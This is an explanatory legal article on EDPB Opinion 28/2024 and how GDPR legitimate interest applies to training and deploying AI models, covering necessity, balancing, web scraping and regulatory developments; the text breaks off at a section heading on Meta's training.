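# European Data Protection Board Opinion 28/2024: legitimate interest as a legal basis for developing and deploying AI models

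## What the opinion is and the rule it interprets

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that promotes the consistent application of data protection law, adopted an opinion on AI models and personal data, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Much of it deals with companies that train or run a model on personal data and rely on what the law calls a legitimate interest instead of asking for consent. The EDPB wrote it for the national data protection authorities, the regulators that have to judge such companies.

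The opinion interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name in a news article or a forum post that someone could trace to its writer. Processing such data requires a legal basis, and Article 6(1) GDPR offers six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, is responsible for choosing one that fits. A company that trains a language model on text by or about millions of people, whom the GDPR calls data subjects, therefore needs a basis that covers all of them.

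Consent is rarely a practical legal basis for training AI models. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, observes that controllers often seek it almost by reflex, although the GDPR sets strict conditions for it and people can always withdraw it. When developers collect text from the open web, it is often difficult, impracticable or even impossible to identify and inform the people whose data they collect at that scale, according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A developer who cannot identify people cannot ask for their consent. A company that trains on its own users' data could ask, but it would have to leave out everyone who refused or never answered. The other legal bases are not much help either. Most people in a training set have no contract with the developer, and no law obliges a private company to build a chatbot.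 Private developers therefore often turn to legitimate interest.

Article 6(1)(f) GDPR permits processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or of a third party, unless the interests or fundamental rights and freedoms of the data subjects override that interest. Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks. The rule breaks down into three steps:

1. The controller or a third party pursues a legitimate interest.
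2. The processing is necessary for that interest (the necessity test).
3. The data subjects' interests, rights and freedoms do not override it (the balancing test).

The steps are cumulative, so a controller must satisfy all of them. It should work through them and document the result before the processing starts. A controller that relies on legitimate interest must also honour the right to object under Article 21 GDPR, which lets data subjects oppose the processing on grounds relating to their own situation.

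The GDPR ranks no legal basis above another, as the EDPB recalls in paragraph 60 of the opinion. Lawyers have sometimes treated legitimate interest as a last resort, which Wery calls mistaken. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interest in general, warn controllers against choosing it automatically because it looks less constraining than the alternatives. Developers turn to Article 6(1)(f) because consent is difficult to get, but that difficulty is not evidence that they meet the article's conditions.

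### The Irish request

Ireland's data protection authority requested the opinion on 4 September 2024, telling the EDPB that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models. Many of the largest US technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority supervises a large share of the firms that train big models. It made the request under Article 64(2) GDPR, which allows any national authority, the Chair of the EDPB or the European Commission to ask the EDPB for an opinion on a matter of general application, or on one with effects in more than one member state. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), a presentation from the EDPB's secretariat, similarly describes the authorities as each developing a national position while the models affected people across the EU.

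The request contained four questions, here in simplified form:

1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data, and how can a controller show that it does?
2. How should a controller that relies on legitimate interest to create, update or develop a model show that this basis is appropriate, both for data it collected from people directly and for data it got elsewhere?
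3. How should it show the same for processing that takes place after training, in the model or in a system built around it?
4. If a developer processed personal data unlawfully to create a model, what does that mean for the lawfulness of using the model afterwards?

The three-step test answers the second and third questions. The first and fourth bear on it because the test matters only where someone processes personal data. On the first, the EDPB said that authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that it counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. On the fourth, it said that unlawful training may affect the lawfulness of later use while the model still holds personal data, but should not affect the operation of an anonymous model. Armangau, in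 *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use*, reported a stronger rule than the EDPB laid down, namely that companies may not deploy models built on illegally processed data. The GDPR can still apply to the operator of an anonymous model, since users may type personal data into it and the operator needs a legal basis for processing that data.

The GDPR gives the EDPB eight weeks to adopt an opinion of this kind, with six more if the subject is complex. The Chair and the Irish authority declared the file complete on 13 September, the Chair extended the deadline, and the EDPB adopted the opinion on 17 December, a few days before the fourteen weeks ran out. Jambert and De Cicco list the drawbacks of this format: the request fixes the scope, the deadline makes it hard to consult the public beforehand, and consultation afterwards is impossible because the opinion is final on adoption.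 By contrast, the EDPB writes guidelines on its own initiative and usually publishes a draft for public consultation.

### What force it has

The EDPB addressed the opinion to the national authorities, and in paragraph 15, it asks them to take "utmost account" of it when they investigate. The opinion is not binding, but if an authority does not follow an opinion of this type, another authority concerned or the Commission can bring the matter back to the EDPB, which can then issue a binding decision under Article 65 GDPR. Courts can interpret the GDPR differently, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on its meaning.

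In the opinion, the EDPB did not examine any particular model or approve any developer's practices. It stressed that the opinion does not change controllers' obligations, in particular accountability under Article 5(2) GDPR, which makes a controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for being able to prove that it does. A company under investigation therefore cannot rely on the opinion alone and has to produce its own assessment of its processing.

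The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for large technology firms, told Armangau that the opinion "means that AI models can be properly trained using personal data". This is right only in that the EDPB accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for training; each developer must still qualify. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights group EDRi was concerned that giving national authorities so much discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement. Ireland had asked for a common position, but the opinion gives authorities a list of things to consider. Two authorities could use that list, weigh the same facts differently and reach opposite results, and it would be hard to say that either had failed to follow the opinion. The procedure for a binding decision, which applies when an authority ignores an opinion, would therefore do little to prevent such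 inconsistency.

### Phases, data and models

In the opinion, the EDPB divides the life of an AI model into two phases. The development phase covers everything before the model goes into use: writing code, collecting and preparing training data, and training the model. The deployment phase covers everything to do with the model's use. The EDPB also distinguishes first-party data, which are personal data the controller collected from the data subjects, from third-party data, which the controller obtained elsewhere, for example from a data broker or through web scraping. Web scraping is the automated collection of information from publicly available online sources such as news sites, social media, forums and personal websites.

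A retailer might train a customer service chatbot on its old conversations with customers, which are first-party data, and on posts it scraped from public forums about household appliances, which are third-party data. Collecting this data and training the model both belong to the development phase. When the chatbot goes live and customers type in their names and complaints, the retailer is processing personal data in the deployment phase. Whether data are first-party or third-party doesn't depend on whether they are public. A social network that trains on its own users' posts is using first-party data even if anyone can read them, while a rival that scrapes the same posts is using third-party data.

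The EDPB acknowledges that real projects don't always divide neatly into two phases. For instance, developers fine-tune and update models that are already in use. The stages within a phase may form one processing activity or several, with different purposes and sometimes different controllers, so authorities should first identify which activity they are examining. The retailer may have to go through the three steps more than once, and satisfying them for training does not mean it satisfies them for running the chatbot.

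The opinion covers only models trained with personal data. It distinguishes the model, which is the product of training, from the system around it. In the retailer's case, the system includes the chat window and any filters between the model and the customer.

### What the opinion leaves out

Paragraph 17 names five subjects that the EDPB did not analyse, while warning that they may still matter a great deal:

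- special categories of personal data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation (Article 9 GDPR);
- automated decisions about individuals, including profiling (Article 22);
- whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which the controller first collected them (Article 6(4));
- data protection impact assessments, which controllers must carry out when processing is likely to pose a high risk (Article 35);
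- data protection by design (Article 25(1)).

The first omission is the most serious for scraped data. Article 9 GDPR prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. A developer can therefore pass all three steps of the legitimate interest test and still violate Article 9.

The Court of Justice made this problem worse in July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. In a passage the opinion quotes, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. Scraping closely resembles this situation. If one post in the retailer's forum data mentions that a neighbour has diabetes, the set contains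 health data, and a collection of billions of pages will contain a great many such remarks.

The exception for special categories of data that people have manifestly made public themselves is narrower than it sounds. The Court asks whether the data subject intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public. The EDPB adds, citing an earlier report by its ChatGPT taskforce, that public availability alone does not show this. The neighbour with diabetes did not write the post, so the post does not show that the neighbour intended to make the information public. In its July 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB confirms that a developer who scrapes special categories of data needs an Article 9(2) exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6, though it also discusses some leeway for data collected incidentally.

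### The companion texts

The opinion relies on the EDPB's more general guidelines on legitimate interest, which cover any kind of processing (the 2024 guidelines). When the EDPB adopted the opinion, these guidelines were still a draft, dated 8 October 2024. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the public consultation on them from 9 October to 20 November 2024. The final version followed on 10 November 2026, so the opinion's footnotes cite a text that the EDPB has since replaced.

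The final guidelines keep the same three cumulative steps, but some of the contents changed, mostly in controllers' favour. According to Wery, the EDPB now gives commercial interests fuller recognition, accepts that legitimate interests can differ in weight, and counts the benefits of the processing in the balance. He also reports that safeguards the GDPR already requires now count in the balance. This is in tension with paragraph 97 of the opinion, where the EDPB, citing the draft, warned against confusing mitigating measures (safeguards that a controller adds to tip the balance in its favour) with measures the law requires anyway. The EDPB's summary of the final guidelines lists "(additional) measures" among the factors to weigh, and the bracketed word is consistent with Wery's reading, though not explicit. Wery thinks it is still an open question how far an authority may replace a controller's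 judgement with its own when the controller had discretion.

The other companion text is the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI (the draft scraping guidelines), the source of the points above about finding data subjects and about Article 9. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments from 8 July to 30 October. The draft is narrower in scope than the opinion. It covers private organisations that scrape data to train generative models, have someone else scrape for them, or reuse a dataset that another organisation has scraped. It does not cover a company's use of its own data, so in the retailer's case it would apply to the forum posts but not to the old customer conversations. The EDPB had published no final version by mid-November, and the law firm Reed Smith does not expect one before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*).

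## Is there a legitimate interest, and are personal data necessary?

The first two steps of the test concern what the controller wants from the processing and whether it needs personal data to get it. Most developers will pass the first step easily. The second is harder because they have to justify the amount and kind of data they use.

### Step one: the interest

In paragraph 67, the EDPB defines an interest as the broader stake or benefit that a controller or third party may have in a processing activity. An interest is wider than the purpose of the processing. The retailer's interest might be to help customers faster and at lower cost, while its purpose is to train a chatbot that can answer their questions. Under paragraph 68, an interest is legitimate only if it is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real and present rather than speculative.

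On lawfulness, the EDPB cites an October 2024 Court of Justice judgment about the Dutch lawn tennis association, in which the Court stressed that a legitimate interest cannot be contrary to the law. A footnote lists rules that authorities may need to consider, including the ban on targeting advertising at minors, the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, and copyright. Copyright could matter a great deal for scraping. If training on a collection of news articles infringes the publishers' rights, an authority could hold that the developer fails step one, even though the publishers are not the people whose data are at stake. Because data protection authorities are not copyright courts, they will probably hesitate to do so unless a court has already found an infringement.

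Controllers mostly fail the other two criteria through carelessness. A retailer that keeps every customer conversation because it may want to use them for AI one day has a speculative interest. If its assessment describes the interest as "business purposes", the interest is not precise. Controllers must also tell data subjects which interest they are pursuing, as the EDPB notes in the final 2024 guidelines, so a vague description ends up in the privacy notice and gives people little to object to.

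In paragraph 69, the EDPB gives three examples of what may be a legitimate interest in the context of AI models:

- developing a conversational agent to assist users;
- developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour;
- improving threat detection in an information system.

These examples pass step one, but the EDPB still subjects them to the other two steps. A company that builds a chatbot therefore cannot rely on paragraph 69 alone to train it on any data it chooses. Step one is easy to pass, and in the 2023 Meta case the Court did not rule out even "product improvement" as a legitimate interest.

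Fraud prevention and security have firmer support than the chatbot because the GDPR itself mentions them. Recital 47 recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and recital 49 does the same for network and information security, in both cases only as far as the processing is strictly necessary. In the final 2024 guidelines, the EDPB gives each its own section among the contexts in which controllers may consider this legal basis. A company that trains a threat detector on its login records therefore has little to prove at step one, but must still show at step two that the processing is strictly necessary. If it used the same records to measure how long its employees spend at their desks, the security interest would not cover that use, and the company would need to state another interest and repeat the assessment.

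Companies that build fraud detectors often want to keep them secret. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, quotes the Irish authority acknowledging that criminals might evade such a system if they learned that it existed or how it worked. The authority has nonetheless told controllers that they must inform people before the processing, and that explaining it afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. A bank could presumably tell its customers that it trains a fraud model on their transactions without revealing which patterns trigger an alert.

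### Models with no fixed use

The developer of a general-purpose language model has a harder time stating its interest precisely. People will use the model to draft letters, write code and summarise medical articles, and the developer cannot list these uses when it starts collecting data. If it says only that it is building a model that can do many things, that is true but hardly a clearly articulated interest.

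In paragraph 64 of the opinion, on the purpose of the processing, the EDPB says that a developer should know something about the context even if it doesn't yet know how it will deploy the model. Authorities should expect the developer to describe the type of model, its expected functions, whether the developer plans to use it internally or sell it, and whether the aim is mainly research or commerce. On the interest itself, paragraph 50 of the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines recommends that a developer that hasn't decided on the precise use refer to the objective of developing the model. The developer should say in particular whether that objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

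This gives developers a way to satisfy step one, but it requires very little of them. "Commercial and external" describes nearly every large language model on the market, so an authority learns almost nothing from it. The EDPB also says, in paragraph 78, that defining the interest more precisely makes it easier to see the real benefits and risks in the balancing test. A developer that uses only the labels from paragraph 50 may satisfy step one but have very little to cite in its favour at step three. It would do better to supply the detail from paragraph 64 as well.

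### Step two: the two halves of the necessity test

The EDPB assesses necessity by asking whether the processing will allow the controller to pursue its purpose and whether there is no less intrusive way of pursuing it (paragraph 72).

The first question is whether using the data serves the interest at all. A footnote quotes Advocate General Rantos, one of the senior lawyers who advise the Court of Justice, who wrote in the Meta case that it is not enough for processing "merely to be of use to the controller". The processing must be closely linked to the interest. Forum posts about household appliances can help the retailer's chatbot learn how people describe a leaking dishwasher. Posts from the same forum's dating section would contribute nothing, although they would take almost no extra effort to scrape.

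Sometimes the personal details are what make the data useful. The EDPB accepts that a controller may process personal data to avoid bias and errors in a model if it identifies this clearly within the purpose, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. (Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones.)

Most disputes will be about whether personal data are necessary. Under paragraph 73, authorities should compare the volume of personal data processed with less intrusive alternatives that may reasonably be available, and check whether the amount is proportionate to the interest. Under the same paragraph, processing personal data is not necessary if the purpose could also be pursued with a model that involves no personal data. Technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a controller meet the test, even if they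 do not make the data anonymous.

In the draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB says that data minimisation, the principle that personal data must be limited to what the purpose needs, does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. It does require an assessment before scraping begins, so that the developer does not collect personal data it does not need. In paragraph 52, the EDPB adds that narrowing the collection criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, may be "crucial" for meeting the necessity condition, and names pseudonymised and synthetic data as possible less intrusive alternatives.

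The draft also distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping. A targeted scraper follows criteria such as a language, a topic or a list of sites. An untargeted one follows every link it discovers, which increases the risk that the controller knows little about what personal data it holds. A controller that cannot describe the data will find it difficult to show at step two that it needs them.

### First-party and third-party data

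According to paragraph 74 of the opinion, the less intrusive means available may depend on whether the controller has a direct relationship with the data subjects. The EDPB doesn't explain how, but refers to the tennis association judgment. The association had passed its members' data to sponsors for payment. The Court observed that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. This would have left them in control and limited the disclosure to the data of those who agreed.

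If that reasoning applied in full to AI training, a company relying on legitimate interest to train on its own users' data would in effect need their consent, because asking people first is nearly always less intrusive than not asking. The EDPB notes that the judgment concerned disclosure to third parties, which differs from training a model in-house. Consent may also be less practical for training, since a sponsor's mailing list works just as well for the members who agree to be on it, but a model trained only on volunteers' data may serve everyone else less well. Whether it does depends on the model, and the company would have to show that it does.

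A scraper can't ask the people whose data it collects, so this alternative is unavailable for third-party data. It would be odd if the scraper benefited from that, since it has no relationship with those people. It can still choose its sources selectively and filter out some of the data.

### How good does the alternative have to be?

The opinion is not entirely consistent about how effective an alternative to processing personal data must be. Paragraph 73 refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". But footnote 57, to paragraph 72, quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro in *Huber*, a 2008 case about a central German register that held data on citizens of other EU countries. He wrote that the alternative need not be the most effective one, and that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". The rule in paragraph 73 itself depends only on whether the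 purpose is "also possible" without personal data, which seems closer to adequacy than to equal effectiveness.

The difference is large for AI models because more training data often brings some improvement, even if it is tiny. Under the stricter reading of "just as effectively", a developer could defend its last million records by pointing to a gain of a fraction of a percent, and the necessity test would rarely exclude anything. If adequate performance is enough, the developer has to stop adding data once the model does its job. The obvious objection is that authorities would then decide how good a product a company may build, which they are badly placed to do.

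On the better reading of current law, a less intrusive alternative rules out necessity only if it is equally effective. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and in *Huber* the Court accepted that a central register could be necessary if it allowed the authorities to apply the residence rules more effectively. The EDPB kept "just as effectively" in the summary of its final 2024 guidelines, and in paragraph 51 of the draft scraping guidelines it restates the second half of the test as whether there is an "equally effective and less intrusive way". Paragraph 72 of Opinion 28/2024 had stated that half without the words "equally effective".

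This gives developers less room than it might seem. The alternative has to be equally effective only for the stated purpose, and a higher benchmark score may not serve that purpose. A retailer whose purpose is to answer questions about deliveries and repairs cannot justify using extra personal data by showing that they make the chatbot better at writing poetry. Authorities can also rely on the last part of paragraph 73 to find the amount of data disproportionate to a marginal gain. A loosely worded purpose, such as building the best possible assistant, would make almost any data necessary, so authorities have good reason to be strict about precision at step one.

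### A support chatbot and a threat detector

As an invented example of how the test might work, suppose the retailer has 2 million old support chats. It masks the names, addresses and order numbers in 300,000 of them and trains a chatbot on those. Its staff grade the chatbot's answers to new customer questions and find them as good as those of a chatbot trained on all 2 million unmasked chats.

The retailer's own evidence shows that the other 1.7 million chats add nothing to the purpose, so training on them fails step two and the balancing test is not reached. Training on the names and addresses in the chats it did use fails for the same reason. Training on the 300,000 masked chats may pass step two, but it still needs a legal basis, because a customer who describes an unusual accident with a tumble dryer may be identifiable without a name. If the retailer could have trained an equally good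 chatbot on product manuals and synthetic conversations, even the masked chats would have been unnecessary.

To make this comparison, the retailer had to train on all 2 million chats, and only then discovered that this processing was unnecessary. A more careful retailer would start with a small masked sample and add chats until the answers stop improving. The opinion doesn't prescribe this procedure, but the results would be good evidence for the retailer's records.

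Suppose the retailer's security team trains a model to spot break-ins to customer accounts. The training data are login records with account identifiers, network addresses, device details and times. One sign of a break-in is an account that logs in from Lisbon and, ten minutes later, from Jakarta. If the team deletes the account identifiers, it can't link the two logins, and if it deletes the network addresses, it loses their locations. The team could replace each account identifier with a consistent code during training, but once the detector is running, someone has to be able to trace an alert back to the account and lock it.

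Here the identifiers are necessary because the task is to follow particular accounts and connections. The team still has to leave out data the detector does not use, such as the text of customers' messages or their purchase history. If two months of records train the detector just as well as five years, the older records are unnecessary for the same reason as the 1.7 million chats.

### What the Irish authority reports

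Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has applied these questions to more AI products than most authorities have. From 2021 to 2025, it dealt with companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok about roughly 180 AI products and services, according to a report it published in September 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The DPC calls the use of legitimate interest for AI training a critical area of focus, and says it secured significant improvements in companies' legal basis and data minimisation. Most of its dealings ended in recommendations.

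The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies bring their plans to the authority before launch, and it tries to change them. The improvements are evidence that companies' first drafts often fell short in the authority's view, but they are not findings that the revised products passed the three-step test. The authority is also reporting on its own success.

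LinkedIn made such changes before it began training on its users' data in November 2025. It reduced the scope of the personal data, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information, according to the summary in Open Legal Blog Archive's *dpc statement on linkedin ai training* (2025). It also had to report within five months on how well the measures worked. Meta had to improve its data minimisation too, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's review, *DPC Annual Report 2025*. Both companies were able to train, but the authority pressed them on which data they would use.

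The Data Protection Commission goes further on private communications. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, says that training on them does not comply with the GDPR. The statement concerns email and direct messages that companies access through AI agents, so it does not settle whether companies may train on support chats, which customers address to the company itself.

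### A GDPR article for AI

In November 2025, while the authorities were working this out case by case, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The article would let controllers rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI if they met the necessity and balancing tests and provided safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

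The main argument for such an article is legal certainty, because a provision in the GDPR, unlike the opinion, would bind every authority and court in the EU. Governments that support the package also expect savings. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council presidency, said the package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation.

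Campaigners see Article 88c as a gift to large AI companies. Max Schrems, who founded the privacy group noyb, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". This overstates what the article alone would do, since necessity and balancing would remain. But authorities and courts might well read a special article on AI as a hint to apply both steps leniently. It would also favour one technology in a law that is meant to be technology-neutral. For example, a retailer could cite the statute to support its interest in training a model on its support chats, but would have to argue for its interest in studying them with ordinary statistics.

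Some of the criticism comes from lawyers who advise companies. White cites an article by Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who argues that the Commission's original proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify". Article 88c seems unlikely to have simplified much, because it settled step one, which developers already pass fairly easily, and left them with the same arguments about steps two and three.

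In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package. White reports that they objected to another of the Commission's proposals, a narrower definition of personal data. That change could have mattered more to AI developers than Article 88c, because data outside the definition need no legal basis.

The Council deleted Article 88c from its working text in spring 2026, but reopened the matter on 21 October, when it agreed its negotiating mandate (document ST 14756/2026). The mandate keeps the existing definition of personal data. According to White, it also adds "clarifications on the lawful ground" for processing personal data in AI training, along with the need for appropriate safeguards.

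Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council would allow companies to train on personal data, even if not pseudonymised, where this is in their legitimate interest. Article 6 GDPR would remain the legal basis, which Rudl calls rather shaky, and people would keep a right to object. The Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms. On this account, the mandate would mostly confirm what the EDPB already accepts, and a developer would still have to show that it needs the data.

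Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, although the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate a final text. The AI Act amendments in force since July 2026 are separate legislation and do not change Article 6(1)(f).

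## Weighing the interest against people's rights and expectations

A developer that passes the first two steps can still fail the balancing test. Neither the GDPR nor the opinion provides a scale for comparing the developer's interest with the data subjects' interests and rights.

### Interests and rights on both sides

The strength of the controller's interest also matters. In the final 2024 guidelines, the EDPB lists the nature and source of the interest among the factors, and Wery notes that the weight of a commercial interest varies with its nature and context. A bank that trains a model to catch fraud would probably start from a stronger position than a shop that wants to write its adverts more cheaply.

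According to paragraph 77 of the EDPB's opinion, data subjects' main interest while a developer is building a model is keeping control over their own data. Once the model is in use, they may also have a financial interest in it, for example if they use it in their work, and they may benefit from it, for example by getting better healthcare. Some of these interests can therefore count in favour of the processing.

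The EDPB then considers rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, starting with privacy and data protection. A developer can endanger these rights by scraping personal data against people's wishes or without their knowledge. After the model is released, an attacker may be able to work out from its answers whether a particular person's data was in the training set (membership inference), or extract that data.

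Paragraph 80 adds harms less related to leaks. Mass data collection may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves, which undermines freedom of expression. One reason, according to the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines, is that someone who posts anonymously may fear that a model with a web search tool could identify them. An employer that uses a model to preselect job applications may affect applicants' right to work, and a model that disadvantages people because of their nationality or gender threatens their right to non-discrimination.

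AI models can also support people's rights. The EDPB's examples include a model that identifies harmful content online, which may protect people's mental integrity, and models that make it easier to get information or education. Authorities may consider such benefits to data subjects when weighing the interests, but only together with all the other factors (paragraph 82).

### Impact

The impact on data subjects depends on the nature of the data, the context of the processing and its further consequences. Data can be highly private without belonging to the special categories in Article 9 GDPR. The EDPB gives financial and location data as examples, and says that using them to develop or deploy a model may have a serious impact. The context includes how much data the controller processes about each person, how many people it affects, whether it combines datasets, and whether the data subjects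 are children or the controller's own customers.

Most of these factors weigh against scraping. Because it indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many people, the EDPB expects it to have significant impacts on them unless there are sufficient safeguards. The draft scraping guidelines add that people rarely delete what they publish online, so a scraper may collect material from many years of someone's life. Even people who know about the scraping find it difficult to keep their data out of reach, and developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

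Under paragraph 90 of the opinion, authorities should consider how likely the consequences are, given the controller's safeguards, so a developer could argue that any single post contributes almost nothing to a large model, which will probably never reproduce it. But the EDPB also counts the number of data subjects towards the severity of the risk, so a developer can't rely only on the low risk to each person. If a model trained on data about 200 million people revealed something damaging about one in 100,000 of them, it would harm 2,000 people.

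When a model processes personal data from both its training set and its users, authorities should distinguish the risks to people in the training data from the risks to users (paragraph 89). Someone whose forum post helped train the retailer's chatbot may never have shopped there. That person bears the risk that the chatbot will repeat something from the post, while the customers who use it get faster answers. An authority that looked only at the average effect could overlook the harm to the person who wrote the post because the customers benefit.

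Unlawful training also makes the test harder to pass for later use of the model, but does not automatically decide the outcome. If a developer had no legal basis for training and the model still contains personal data, an authority should take this into account when the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model (paragraph 123). The training may have increased the risks to data subjects, or they may not expect the later use. The same applies to a company that takes over someone else's model. If the retailer bought a model after a court had found its training unlawful, it could not ignore the judgment. The authority would consider how serious the violation was and whether filters or access limits prevent the model from disclosing the data.

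### Reasonable expectations

Recital 47 GDPR asks whether data subjects can reasonably expect, "at the time and in the context of the collection", that processing for the purpose in question may take place. If they can't, their interests may well override the controller's. For the development phase, the EDPB lists these contextual factors in paragraph 93:

- whether the data were publicly available;
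- the relationship between the data subject and the controller, if there is one;
- the nature of the service and the context of the collection;
- the source of the data, including its privacy settings;
- the potential further uses of the model;
- whether people know that their data are online at all.

Leaving information out of a privacy notice can make processing less expected, but under paragraph 92, meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements is not enough to make it expected. Otherwise a company could create the expectation it needed by adding a sentence to its privacy policy. Conference slides published by DSRI (2025) quote a notice from the AI company xAI that lists model training alongside purposes such as identifying usage trends and finding new customers. Few users are likely to form an expectation about AI training from that list. According to the slides, a notice can also create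 or undermine expectations only from the moment people receive it. For example, a notice from 2026 can't explain what someone expected when they posted a photo in 2012.

In the deployment phase, it may matter who benefits from the data. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are vegetarian will probably expect it to remember this when suggesting recipes. They have less reason to expect the company to use the conversation to improve the chatbot for everyone. The EDPB says this difference may be relevant, as may whether users knew they were providing personal data so that the model could adapt to them (paragraph 95). Personalisation benefits the user who provided the data and affects only that user's service, while general improvement mostly benefits the company and other customers, and the user may never notice it.

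*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the 2023 judgment mentioned earlier, concerned Meta's practice of combining its users' Facebook data with data about what they did on other websites and apps. The Court of Justice did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its significant impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. The Court had particular doubts where the user was a child. The judgment does not decide whether companies may train AI on posts that users chose to make public, because tracking people across the web is more intrusive. It does show that a company can pass step one with product improvement and still fail step three.

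### The source site's policy

Two examples in the draft scraping guidelines show how people's reasonable expectations depend on the source site's policy. In Example 4, a person uploads data to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. The EDPB concludes that the person can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data to develop AI models. The platform in Example 5 uses robots.txt, a file for telling crawlers to stay away, and CAPTCHA tests to keep out bots. It also states that it doesn't allow anyone to use its users' data to develop AI. Its users cannot reasonably expect such scraping.

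Example 5 is convincing, since a scraper can hardly claim that people expected it to ignore a prohibition. Example 4 is weaker because it relies heavily on what the platform tells its users, although the EDPB says elsewhere in the same draft that information alone does not make processing expected. It also covers only people who upload their own data. If someone uploads a photo of a colleague, the colleague never gets the platform's warning. The platform also sets the policy, perhaps for commercial reasons, even though its users' privacy is at stake.

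Many sites fall between the two examples because they neither prohibit scraping nor warn anyone about it. The EDPB says the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent, but authorities cannot infer from this what users of such a site can expect. They would have to rely on the other factors, such as whether the data were publicly visible and whether the people concerned were minors or public figures.

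### Does awareness make training easier to justify?

Many people now know that companies train AI on what they find online. If expectations depended only on what people know, scraping would become easier to justify as it became more common. For example, a company that scraped without permission in 2020 would have helped create the awareness that others rely on in 2026.

In paragraph 64 of the draft scraping guidelines, the EDPB accepts that people may know third parties can collect and reuse what they publish. But it says this awareness does not make such reuse expected in every case, because expectations also depend on the situation, the purpose, the controller's interest and the type of data. It adds that the impact of generative models may change as their capabilities do. Someone who expects a company to train a translation model on their restaurant reviews may not expect another company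 to clone their voice from a video.

This reply only limits the argument from awareness, because the EDPB still gives awareness some weight even where the scraper has no direct relationship with the data subject. Recital 47 also ties expectations to the time of collection, which is awkward for scraped data. A social network collects a post when the user writes it, but a scraper may collect the same post fifteen years later. Read literally, the recital would let the scraper rely on what people know in 2026, even though the user could not have taken that knowledge into account when writing the post in 2011. It would be fairer to also consider what the user could have expected when they published it.

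People's awareness of scraping can also count against the developer. Those who expect companies to scrape everything they write may write less or avoid certain subjects, which is the self-censorship the EDPB warns about in paragraph 80. An authority that counts awareness in favour of scraping should therefore also ask whether that awareness has changed people's behaviour.

### The chatbot and the threat detector

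Training the retailer's support chatbot on most of the 300,000 masked chats would probably pass this step. The retailer has a direct relationship with its customers and can write to them before training, most of the chats are about deliveries and repairs, and customers may get quicker answers. Expectations are the weak point, because a customer who wrote about a broken dishwasher in 2021 had little reason to expect the message to be used to train AI. Some chats also need separate treatment, such as those in which customers explain why they cannot pay an instalment. The scraped forum posts are harder to justify, since their authors may have no connection with the retailer, and if the forum prohibits scraping for AI, Example 5 counts against using them.

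The case for the threat detector is stronger. People expect an online shop to watch for break-ins to their accounts, even if they don't know how. The people in the training data are mostly customers whose accounts the detector protects, so the benefits largely go to the people who bear the risks. But login records can show roughly where someone was at a given time, and a false alarm could lock a customer out. The balance would probably favour the retailer as long as it used the records only for security.

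### Meta's training on public posts

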